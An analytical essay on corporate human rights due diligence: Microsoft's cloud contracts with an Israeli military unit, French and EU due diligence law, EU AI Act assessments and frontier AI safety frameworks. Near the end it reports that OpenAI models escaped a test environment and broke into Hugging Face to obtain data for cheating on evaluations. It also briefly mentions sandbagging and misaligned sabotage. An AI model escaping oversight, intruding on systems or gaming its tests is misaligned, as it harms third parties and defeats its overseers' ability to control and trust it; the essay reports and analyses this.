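The UN Guiding Principles call for more from companies in conflict zones, where the risk of gross abuses is greatest. Under heightened due diligence, a company studies the conflict as well as its own operations. It asks who is fighting, whom each side is harming and how its business could affect the violence, and reviews these questions as the situation changes. The Institute for Human Rights and Business adds that the company should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance. The company should also ask whether it has enough leverage to make a warring party follow the laws of war, and consider leaving if it lacks that leverage.

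The outbreak of war in October 2023 gave Microsoft an obvious reason to re-examine every contract with the Israeli military. The company closely reviewed Israel's emergency requests for help in rescuing hostages, approving some and refusing others. It has not said that it gave similar scrutiny at that time to its ordinary contracts, which it calls a standard commercial relationship.

In June 2023, the law firm Foley Hoag published an assessment, commissioned by Microsoft, of the company's sales of cloud and AI services to US police and immigration agencies. Foley Hoag found that Microsoft's teams did not usually follow a formal process for identifying human rights risks. Microsoft had asked the firm not to cover military customers, but Foley Hoag advised the company to consider assessing those too. Ekō and the investor groups, who describe the assessment, found no public sign that Microsoft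 had done so.

Microsoft already restricted government purchases of face recognition, where the danger is easy to see. Storage looks harmless, and testing Azure before its release would not have revealed this problem, because the risk came from who the customer was and what it stored. A developer that reviews only what an AI model can do could miss a dangerous customer in the same way.

The documents summarising the 2021 meeting do not mention Palestinians, the people at risk, and Microsoft does not mention interviewing any Palestinians in either review. Speaking to people under surveillance could endanger them, but the company could at least have consulted rights groups that work with them.

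Microsoft announced five changes in June 2026:

- stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts;
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of its policies as conflicts and projects change, with clearer triggers for extra due diligence;
- more guidance for employees on acceptable uses of its products;
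- a channel for reporting misuse of its technology, anonymously if employees wish.

The work on clearances may matter most. Microsoft does not fully explain it, but an employee with a foreign security clearance may be unable to tell headquarters what a customer is doing. The reporting channel, which opened in November 2025, will help only if employees trust it. Microsoft promises not to retaliate against those who use it, but in 2025 it fired four workers who had joined protests over Gaza. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) argues that the firings may deter others from speaking up. The statement also criticises the five changes for having no deadlines. None of the changes lets Microsoft see more of what customers store, so the company still depends on its staff to ask the right questions before a sale and report what they learn afterwards.

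### The shareholders' proposal

On 1 July 2025, five weeks before the investigation came out, 59 shareholders led by an order of Catholic sisters filed a proposal for Microsoft's annual meeting. They asked the board to publish a report on how well the company's due diligence prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services.

Microsoft's board called the report unnecessary. According to Combs, in *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal*, the board argued that the company's due diligence already followed UN and OECD standards and that third parties had evaluated how well it worked. The shareholders who filed the proposal replied that journalists had uncovered the misuse after Microsoft's own process missed it. They also pointed to customers and partners elsewhere, including Chinese start-ups that later worked with police in Xinjiang.

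Other opponents considered the proposal partisan. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, said in a press release that it was "designed to target Israel". GeekWire reported that JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the league, linked the proposal to the movement to boycott Israel. Of the two main firms that advise shareholders on how to vote, Institutional Shareholder Services supported the proposal and Glass Lewis opposed it.

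The proposal won 26.34% of the vote on 5 December 2025, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. The filers held about $80 million of Microsoft's shares, roughly 0.002% of a company worth some $3.8 trillion, so nearly all the support came from other investors.

The opponents are right that the war in Gaza was the main reason for the proposal, whose supporting statement cites accusations of genocide. But the requested report would cover customers in every country, and Microsoft's failure in May 2025 is a good reason to want one whatever a shareholder thinks of the war. That failure also weakens the board's argument, since an outside firm took part in the May review. A weakness of the proposal is that it does not require an independent author, so the board could meet the request by assessing itself.

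Shareholders will vote on the proposal again on 8 December 2026. This time, the filers hold more than $300 million in shares. The new text, published by the faith-based justice group IPJC, adds concerns about US immigration enforcement and Microsoft's partnership with the data analytics company Palantir. It also says that Microsoft "confirmed" the storage of mass surveillance data, a stronger claim than any in the company's own statements.

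### How Anthropic and Palantir handled similar disputes

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense was over contract terms. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic a $200 million contract, and the military used its Claude models through Palantir's Maven platform. In February 2026, the department demanded the right to put Claude to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused because it believed this would permit fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk, effectively barring it from military contracts, and Anthropic sued. IHRB reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order and that Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

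Anthropic used its leverage over future uses of its models, which Microsoft had not done when it agreed to build the unit's system. But the military had already used Claude in lethal operations before the dispute. Anthropic's condition on surveillance was also narrower than Microsoft's rule. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians anywhere, while Anthropic's condition covered only "domestic" surveillance and so would not have protected Palestinians from a foreign army.

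Palantir has defended its military work instead of limiting it. It announced a partnership with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024. When a protester accused the company of killing Palestinians, its chief executive, Alex Karp, replied, "Mostly terrorists. That's true." IHRB says Palantir appears never to have asked whether targeting systems can tell civilians from combatants. According to The Decoder, Palantir says that Israel's own AI targeting systems predate the partnership and are independent of Palantir's technology. If so, the company is less involved in those systems than its critics suggest, but it would still need to examine how the ministry uses its products. Palantir's shareholders have also asked for such a study. One of the Catholic orders behind the request says 56% of investors outside the company's leadership voted for a human rights impact assessment.

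## When assessment becomes law, and whether it reduces harm

Microsoft's shareholders can ask the company to report on its due diligence, but the board can refuse. France has required due diligence of its largest companies since 2017, and the European Union will follow in 2029. The EU has also created a narrower duty for some organisations that use AI. In France, judges have ordered two companies to rewrite their due diligence plans and a third to compensate six workers. There is much less evidence that any of these laws has reduced harm.

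| Law or method | Who must act | Applies from | Who enforces it | What victims can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French duty of vigilance law | Companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide | 2017 | The Paris civil court, when someone sues | Compensation, if a failure of vigilance caused the harm |
| EU due diligence directive | EU companies with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover; foreign companies with over €1.5 billion in EU turnover | July 2029 | National authorities, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Compensation, if national law makes the company liable |
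| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge credit or price life and health insurance | December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities | No compensation under Article 27 itself |
| HUDERIA | Nobody; it is voluntary | Adopted in 2024 | Nobody | Nothing |

### France's duty of vigilance

A company covered by the French law must publish a vigilance plan and carry it out. Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the plan's five parts: a map of risks, procedures for assessing subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to prevent serious harm, a channel for alerts, and a system for monitoring the measures. These parts are close to the UN's four steps, although the law also covers environmental damage. No regulator checks the plans, so a union or campaign group that sees a problem has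 to notify the company and then go to court.

The first company to lose was the postal group La Poste, which a union sued over undocumented workers in its subsidiaries. The law firm Gide reports that in June 2025 an appeal court upheld criticism of four parts of La Poste's plan, including a risk map that was too general. La Poste had to revise the plan but paid no penalty. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre adds that, to protect trade secrets, the trial court refused to make La Poste publish a list of its suppliers. Without that list, outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone is missing from the risk map.

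In March 2026, a French court awarded compensation under the law for the first time, in a case against the cosmetics company Yves Rocher. In early 2018, 157 of the 379 workers at its Turkish subsidiary joined a union. That May, the subsidiary began dismissing workers, 132 in the first wave, many of them union supporters. As Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen explain in *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, the court found the parent company at fault because its plans for 2017 and 2018 mapped risks at suppliers but left out its own subsidiaries. Yves Rocher had argued that it gave priority to the businesses it controlled least. The court accepted that a company may rank its risks, but only after assessing their gravity and likelihood across everything the law covers.

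The workers also had to show that this fault had caused their dismissal. France's Constitutional Council had ruled in 2017 that the link must be direct, and Yves Rocher pointed out that local managers had done the firing. The court asked instead whether a proper plan could have prevented the dismissals. Before Yves Rocher bought the business in 2012, auditors had warned that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions. After the dismissals, the parent company ordered another audit, changed the local management and helped negotiate a settlement. The court inferred from this that the company could have stepped in earlier.

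Critics object that this comes close to presuming causation whenever a plan has a gap. They have a point, since being able to replace a manager afterwards does not prove that listing the risk in a risk map would have restrained him. But a stricter test would defeat nearly every claim, because nobody can prove what a better plan would have achieved.

The workers won very little. Of the 81 who sued, 72 could not claim because they had signed a 2019 settlement covering the same harm, much as the women at Porgera had signed away their right to sue Barrick. Six of the other nine received €8,000 each, almost eight years after the first dismissals, and their union received €40,000. Awards this small will not deter a multinational by themselves, but a public finding of fault might.

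The third case concerned the oil company TotalEnergies. In June 2026, the court ruled that the company's plan was incomplete because it left out Scope 3 emissions, which come mainly from customers burning its fuel. TotalEnergies has until late December to add these emissions and measures to deal with them. It has appealed, but the order applies in the meantime. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, in *Jugement du 25 juin 2026* (2026), explained that judges can check whether a company's measures are reasonable and match its risk map, but can't write the measures themselves or set a target.

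This judgment treats harm done by customers as a risk of the company's own activities, but it may not help people harmed through AI or cloud services. The court relied on the fact that extracting oil inevitably leads to someone burning it. Most customers of a cloud service do nothing harmful with it, so the argument would be much harder to make about Microsoft and Unit 8200.

### The EU's weakened directive

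The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back before it took effect. In 2026, *Directive (EU) 2026/470* raised the thresholds from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to the levels in the table. The threshold for foreign companies has no minimum number of employees, so the directive would cover an American AI developer with large enough sales in Europe. Member states have until July 2028 to pass the necessary laws, according to CSR in Deutschland, a German government website.

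A company will look for harm in two stages. It first uses reasonably available information, usually without questioning its business partners, to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It then studies those areas in depth. This spares small suppliers from repeated questionnaires. But because the first stage considers likelihood as well as severity, a company could pass over a grave but improbable harm, such as the mercury leak in the invented gold mine. The authorities will not penalise a company that follows the steps properly and still misses a harm.

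The amendments also reduce the role of affected people. A company must still consult them when it identifies harms, draws up action plans and designs remedies, but no longer when it decides whether to suspend a business relationship or chooses indicators to monitor its progress. It must review its measures at least every five years, instead of every year, and sooner if it has reason to think they are failing. The Marlin mine operated for 12 years, so a company on the minimum schedule might have reviewed its measures there twice.

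The EU dropped its common rule on liability, so each country will now decide when a company must pay victims. It also dropped a requirement that countries apply their own liability rules even when foreign law would normally govern the case. That requirement could matter in cases like that of the Yves Rocher workers, who were harmed in Turkey. Turkish law would ordinarily have applied, and the workers won only because the court treated the French law as overriding it. Other countries may give their laws the same force, but they don't have to.

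It is not yet clear how much of the French law will survive. The directive bars member states from departing from its core steps, although they can be stricter on other matters. The Paris court thought it could keep applying France's stricter standard, but Debevoise is more cautious.

From the start, the directive has covered a company's suppliers and the businesses that distribute, transport or store its products, but not what customers do with them. This is its most important limit for AI. It would have done little about Unit 8200's archive, and would do little about a fraudster's use of a chatbot.

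### Rights assessments under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by use, and treats uses such as hiring, policing and welfare as high-risk. Certain organisations must assess the effect on people's rights before they first use a high-risk system. Suppose a city wants an AI system to score applications for housing benefit. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 27*, the city would have to describe:

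1. where the system fits into its handling of applications;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. which groups the system is likely to affect, such as applicants who don't speak the local language well;
4. the specific risks to those groups, such as wrongly refusing a family that then loses its home;
5. how staff will oversee the system;
6. what it will do if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain.

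The city would send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form and update them if circumstances changed. It could reuse parts of an earlier assessment made under data protection law. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warns that this could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection. A narrower assessment could miss a serious harm here, because a family can lose its home through a bad score even if the city handles its data perfectly.

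Article 27 does not require the city to consult applicants, rank the harms by severity or publish its assessment. It also sets no level of risk at which the city must abandon the system, though other laws might prohibit the system. Many high-risk uses need no assessment. For example, a private company that screens job applicants with AI is exempt unless it provides a public service.

The EU has postponed the start of the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Organisations may need the extra time. The EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA (2025), interviewed developers, users and experts, and found that many people working with high-risk AI don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically.

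The duty falls on the organisation using the system because that organisation knows the setting. The developer of a general model can't know which families apply to a particular city for housing benefit, or what happens to them after a refusal. Developers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks to rights, and the Act has separate rules for the most capable general models, but Article 27 does not require a model's developer to assess the model's effects on rights across all its uses. If the developer has made an assessment, the city may rely on it in similar cases.

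The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks this kind of arrangement puts the burden in the wrong place. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), says that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less power and fewer resources. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In practice this will often be both parties, since the city can't retrain the model and the developer can't staff the city's complaints desk. Each therefore needs to assess the part it controls and tell the other what it finds.

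### HUDERIA, and the calls for more law in 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024 to support its new treaty on AI. Assessors first study the system's context to judge how risky it is, then involve the people it may affect, assess the harms and plan how to reduce them. They repeat the process as the system changes. They judge each harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, which are essentially the UN's three components of severity plus likelihood. HUDERIA therefore supplies a way to rank harms and a process for consulting people, both of which Article 27 leaves out. The city could use HUDERIA to complete its Article 27 assessment, but nobody can require it to.

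Two official bodies asked for stronger rules in 2026. One of them, the UN human rights office, reported to the Human Rights Council on what due diligence for AI should involve. Its advice, summarised in CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, is mainly for governments. The office says they should assess AI systems continuously from design to remedy, publish registers of the systems they use, and commission independent impact assessments. If they can't adequately reduce a serious risk, they should not use the system and may need to ban it. The office also wants effective regulation and due diligence requirements for companies throughout the AI supply chain, including developers, data brokers and infrastructure providers.

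The British committee published its report on 14 September, after ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It called for an AI Bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties for organisations that damage people's rights. The UN office and the committee would both go further than Article 27, which lets an organisation identify a grave risk and go ahead anyway.

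### Do these procedures reduce harm?

Most evidence across companies is about whether they follow procedures. In 2020, the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark rated about 230 large companies on what they disclosed, and nearly half scored zero for due diligence. Making the process compulsory helps, but it does not ensure that every company follows it. In 2021, the French campaign groups Sherpa and CCFD-Terre Solidaire could find no vigilance plan for 44 of the 263 companies they believed France's duty of vigilance law covered. Sherpa also brings lawsuits under that law, so it is not neutral.

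The longest record for technology companies comes from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Accusations and actions*. From 2013 to 2023, the Centre collected allegations from the press and campaign groups, and sent over 300 technology companies more than 700 requests to respond. The companies answered 48% of them, a lower rate than in clothing, mining or farming. The rate fell from 57% in 2018 to 40% in 2023. Companies answered 43% of requests about allegations linked to armed conflict, where the UN expects them to take the most care. Meta received the most requests, 43. Apple received 13 and Telegram 11, and neither answered any.

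Companies with a human rights policy answered 62% of requests, and those with no policy, code of conduct or transparency report answered 36%. The Centre treats this as a reason for companies to adopt such policies. But large companies that care about their reputation are probably more likely both to write a policy and to employ someone to answer requests. The fall in the response rate since 2018 is also hard to interpret, because the Centre was contacting more companies by the end of that period.

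A company's reply to an allegation may not show whether anyone is safer. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre cautions that response rates do not reflect a company's conduct. The number of allegations is an equally poor measure of harm, since journalists watch Meta far more closely than an obscure spyware firm. Silence is still a bad sign, because a company that won't discuss an allegation gives its accusers no way to resolve it. The Centre's *Tech companies respond to allegations of gender-based harm* shows that this silence continued after 2023. In 2025, the Centre and a partner asked 11 companies to respond to a report containing more than 200 allegations, and only Foxconn and Samsung did.

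Researchers have sometimes measured how assessment affects people, mostly outside technology. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Richard Locke and colleagues studied Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. They found that monitoring alone had limited results. Conditions improved considerably where Nike also helped factories schedule work better and run more efficiently, which addressed some causes of the poor conditions. This suggests that assessment can help if the company then changes something, but a voluntary programme at one company can't show what a law would do.

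A due diligence law can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In 2010, the United States told companies to check whether minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo and its neighbours were funding armed groups. Many stopped buying there instead. Dominic Parker and colleagues, in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), compared infant deaths near the affected mines with those elsewhere, before and after the law. They estimated that the law raised the probability of an infant dying in nearby villages by at least 143%, probably because mothers could afford less health care. The Congolese government had also banned mining in the area for several months, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the American law. Still, the result supports the UN's advice to use leverage before leaving, and the EU's decision to make suspension a last resort.

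Nobody has comparable evidence that the French law has reduced harm overall, and it would be hard to get. Few companies have a baseline, and a company that starts looking for abuses will report more of them even if conditions are improving. A researcher could compare the suppliers of French companies just above the threshold of 5,000 employees with those of companies just below it, using injury records or interviews that the companies don't control. The AI Act offers a better opportunity because regulators have until December 2027 to start recording, for example, how often benefit offices wrongly refuse people, so that they can later see whether the assessments reduced these errors.

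### The critics and their opponents

Ingrid Landau, a labour law scholar, argued in *Human Rights Due Diligence and the Risk of Cosmetic Compliance* (2019) that companies may respond to these laws with policies and reports that look right but change little. This is a danger when courts and regulators mainly examine documents. Under the TotalEnergies judgment, for example, the company must add a risk to its plan, but the court won't say how far to reduce that risk.

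Defenders can point to Yves Rocher, where the court refused to let a code of conduct make up for a poor risk map. Robert McCorquodale and Justine Nolan, in *The Effectiveness of Human Rights Due Diligence for Preventing Business Human Rights Abuses* (2021), argue more broadly that due diligence can prevent abuse, but think it needs real participation by affected people and proper state oversight. The evidence from Nike is consistent with this view. Their argument supports better laws more than it defends the current ones, because the EU has just weakened its rules on participation.

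Another complaint is that the company being assessed usually pays the assessor, as Goldcorp, Barrick and Facebook all did. In one example from labour auditing, auditors certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi in 2012 as meeting an international labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked doors. Assessors paid by the company can still be critical, as the severe report on Marlin showed, and a company is more likely to open its files to a consultant it has hired. A sensible compromise would be for the company to pay while a regulator or the affected community chooses the assessor.

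Companies increasingly use AI tools to search their supply chains for human rights risks, which may make the problem worse. The legal scholar Galit Sarfaty interviewed technology firms, consultants and campaigners, and studied two suppliers of these tools, Sayari and Assent. She argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Accountability by Algorithm* (2026) that the tools let technology firms decide what counts as a risk and how severe it is, and make it easier to neglect the people affected. A company with thousands of suppliers can't interview everyone, so it needs a way to choose where to look. But the tool should only suggest where to start, and the company should be able to explain the ranking to the people ranked lowest.

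The deepest disagreement is about remedy. Surya Deva, a law professor, argued in *Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence Laws in Europe* (2023) that a duty to follow a process would not be enough to bring rightsholders justice. The French law imposes what lawyers call an obligation of means. A company must take reasonable care, and if it does, it owes nothing under that law even if people are badly hurt. Defenders reply that no company can guarantee the conduct of thousands of suppliers, and that a company facing liability for everything might abandon poor countries, as the mineral buyers did in Congo.

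That is a good reason not to fine a careful company, but a weaker reason to leave its victims without compensation. A law could follow the UN Guiding Principles and make even careful companies pay for harm they cause or contribute to, but not for harm they are only linked to. Due diligence would then affect only whether a company also faced a penalty.

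## What frontier safety frameworks protect now

A due diligence law requires a company to look across its business and find out whom it harms, whereas a frontier safety framework begins with a short list of harms that the developer has chosen. Article 27 of the EU AI Act leaves rights assessments to some of the organisations that use AI, so these lists largely determine which harms can stop a developer from releasing a model. The lists mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI, and they do much less to protect a few hundred people whom a model injures one at a time.

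### Which risks make the list

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks it tests for | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
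| Harm it aims to prevent | "Catastrophic", with no number | "Severe": thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe", with no number |
| Example of a threshold | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | The model helps people with low to medium resources to do additional harm on a severe scale |
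| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" |

A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

The lists overlap, but the risks alone don't easily explain their differences. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Google has what it calls an exploratory threshold for manipulation, meaning a model's ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need a society-wide response. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond but did not think this excused OpenAI from doing its part.

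In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. This framework covers harmful manipulation again but sets no risk levels for it, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI therefore has two lists of frontier risks, which probably differ mainly because of the law.

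OpenAI explains its choices more fully than the other two companies. It puts a capability on its main list only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

1. OpenAI can identify a way in which the harm could come about.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. People could not already do the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Victims would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

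The last criterion resembles irremediability in the UN Guiding Principles. But the UN lets a harm count as severe on one component alone, while OpenAI requires a risk to meet all five criteria. The fourth criterion, that the harm be new, makes little sense from a victim's point of view, since a familiar injury hurts as much as a new one. It is easier to defend as a way to isolate the danger that AI adds. The second excludes risks that nobody can yet measure well. OpenAI puts some of these on a separate research list, including "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in safety tests than in real use.

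### How many victims make a catastrophe?

Of the three main frameworks, only OpenAI's sets a numerical threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of victims. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and gives existential threats as an example. Its threshold for novel weapons adds a benchmark of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. In April, Google added a lower tier for harm that is "significant but not severe". This tier covers only weapons of mass destruction and models that might undermine human control.

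California's SB 53 sets a lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. When OpenAI describes the risks its compliance document covers, it mentions 50 deaths but leaves out the serious injuries that the law also counts.

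New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, but later amendments aligned the definition with California's.

Developers of general-purpose AI can follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code names four risks that every developer of the most capable models must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These developers must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but they decide for themselves whether, say, discrimination by their model is serious and widespread enough to count as one.

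Harm from wrong advice about methotrexate, a common arthritis drug, can fall outside all these definitions. Patients take the drug once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. Suppose a new model, when it answers in one language, tells patients to take it daily. Over a year, 300 people in different towns follow the advice, and all of them die or suffer permanent organ damage.

Each poisoning is a separate incident with one victim, far below California's threshold of more than 50. If a court treated the model's error as a single incident, 300 victims would be enough, but California's list of ways a model can contribute does not include bad medical advice. OpenAI's definition requires thousands of victims. The error would also fail OpenAI's test of newness, because doctors and pharmacists have made it for decades. It fits none of the risks that Anthropic and Google test for.

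Under the UN Guiding Principles, the harm is clearly severe, because nobody can reverse a death. The developer would have to look for errors like this and correct them. It could not rely on victims to report them, since each hospital might see only one case and blame the patient.

### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

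In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It announced the rewrite of its safety rules on 18 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier training run of this kind continues. The company was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

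Anthropic's current promise to delay depends on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model able to automate AI research, Anthropic will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. In other situations it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not commit to one.

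Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. When judging misuse, Google may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, keep its protections stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

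A company that writes its own thresholds can change them. Anthropic changed its definition of automated research in April and again in July. It now considers the threshold not to have been crossed if AI progress holds steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic has a legitimate reason for the change, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which the company admits has been hard to define. Its board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

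Insiders make nearly all release decisions. The main exception is at Anthropic, where the board and the Trust must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that competitors' models already pose. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees decisions. All three companies may consult outside experts, but none commits to consulting the people at risk.

### How twelve frameworks scored

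The most detailed comparison of these policies, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on every criterion. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has also compared the policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have them, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia.

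Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and judging risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
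| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy established practice from other industries without waiting for new science. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. This wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

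Most companies also scored near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks. This may be the most important result for deciding whom to protect, because a developer that tests only for weapons and cyberattacks will not find the methotrexate error, however good those tests are.

The study measured written commitments, so the low scores do not show that the companies are careless in practice. The standard is also demanding. It comes from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, and no AI company had agreed to meet it. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions, though Google's may not have changed much on governance, since its new section on the subject is one paragraph long and names no decision-maker.

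### What developers do about other harms

The frameworks are only part of what developers do about safety. Anthropic addresses other harms through its Usage Policy, which restricts how customers may use its models, and through research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigates covert influence campaigns, and studies bias and users' emotional well-being. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers from October 2026. Google applies its AI Principles and other safety practices to risks outside its framework.

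Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on the testing of a new model. These often cover bias, the model's responses to requests for sexual material involving children, and its ability to help with weapons. A developer might well catch the methotrexate error through a medical test of this kind and would presumably fix it.

But none of the three frameworks makes a release depend on such results. A company can delay a model because it is biased or gives bad medical advice, and its staff may insist on a delay, but the framework does not specify how bad the results must be to require one. Usage policies leave another gap because they mainly restrain people who want to do harm, and the arthritis patients broke no rule by asking how often to take their medicine.

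### Is risk a property of the model?

Domino and Weedon (2026) make a broader criticism of how developers describe risk. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, they argue that much of the debate treats risk as an objective property of AI models, when it is "the result of human choices about what to name, measure, and address". In their view, this favours technical fixes over questions of rights, accountability and remedy, and leaves the management of risk to developers and the experts who test their models.

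Domino and Weedon give two examples from the summer of 2026. In June, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access to a newly released model. Officials feared that users could get round the model's safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. Anthropic disputed this, and the government later lifted the restrictions. They write that discussion centred on the model's abilities and on risk thresholds, even though the government had set out no clear process or standard of evidence.

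Weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on evaluations. News reports described a "rogue" agent and gave less attention to the people who had designed the test, although an OpenAI team had noticed in May that an agent from the experiment was using the internet.

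The second example is stronger. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do, so the lapse came from a human decision. OpenAI's response was also largely technical. It added a monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and increases computing costs by roughly 20%. That is a sensible response to a break-in, but it does not establish who should be held accountable or what the company owes to anyone the break-in harmed.

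But the model's abilities also mattered. If OpenAI had judged them correctly, it would probably have turned the monitoring on. The frameworks also cover circumstances more than the criticism suggests. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends partly on how heavily people rely on an AI system and how much access they give it. When OpenAI changes how it releases a model, for example by letting customers retrain it, it may reassess the model. The criticism is most convincing on remedy, because none of the three frameworks offers anything to people a model has already harmed.

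### The case for a short list

The best reason to concentrate on extreme harms is that there may be little opportunity to learn from them by trial and error. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes, but Stelling and colleagues point out that an AI-enabled biological weapon or the loss of control over an autonomous system could be irreversible or global. The UN Guiding Principles support this priority, since they also put severe and irreversible harms first. Developers also have little need to consult people to know that they want to avoid a deadly pandemic, so the lack of consultation matters less here than it did at the Marlin mine.

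Outsiders would also struggle to do these tests. A university can check a public chatbot for bias, and a hospital can check its medical advice. But to find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses such requests and that it could not safely release. Some evaluations need laboratory work, and a proper study of nuclear weapons needs classified information. If developers neglected these risks to spend more time on bias, few others could do the testing.

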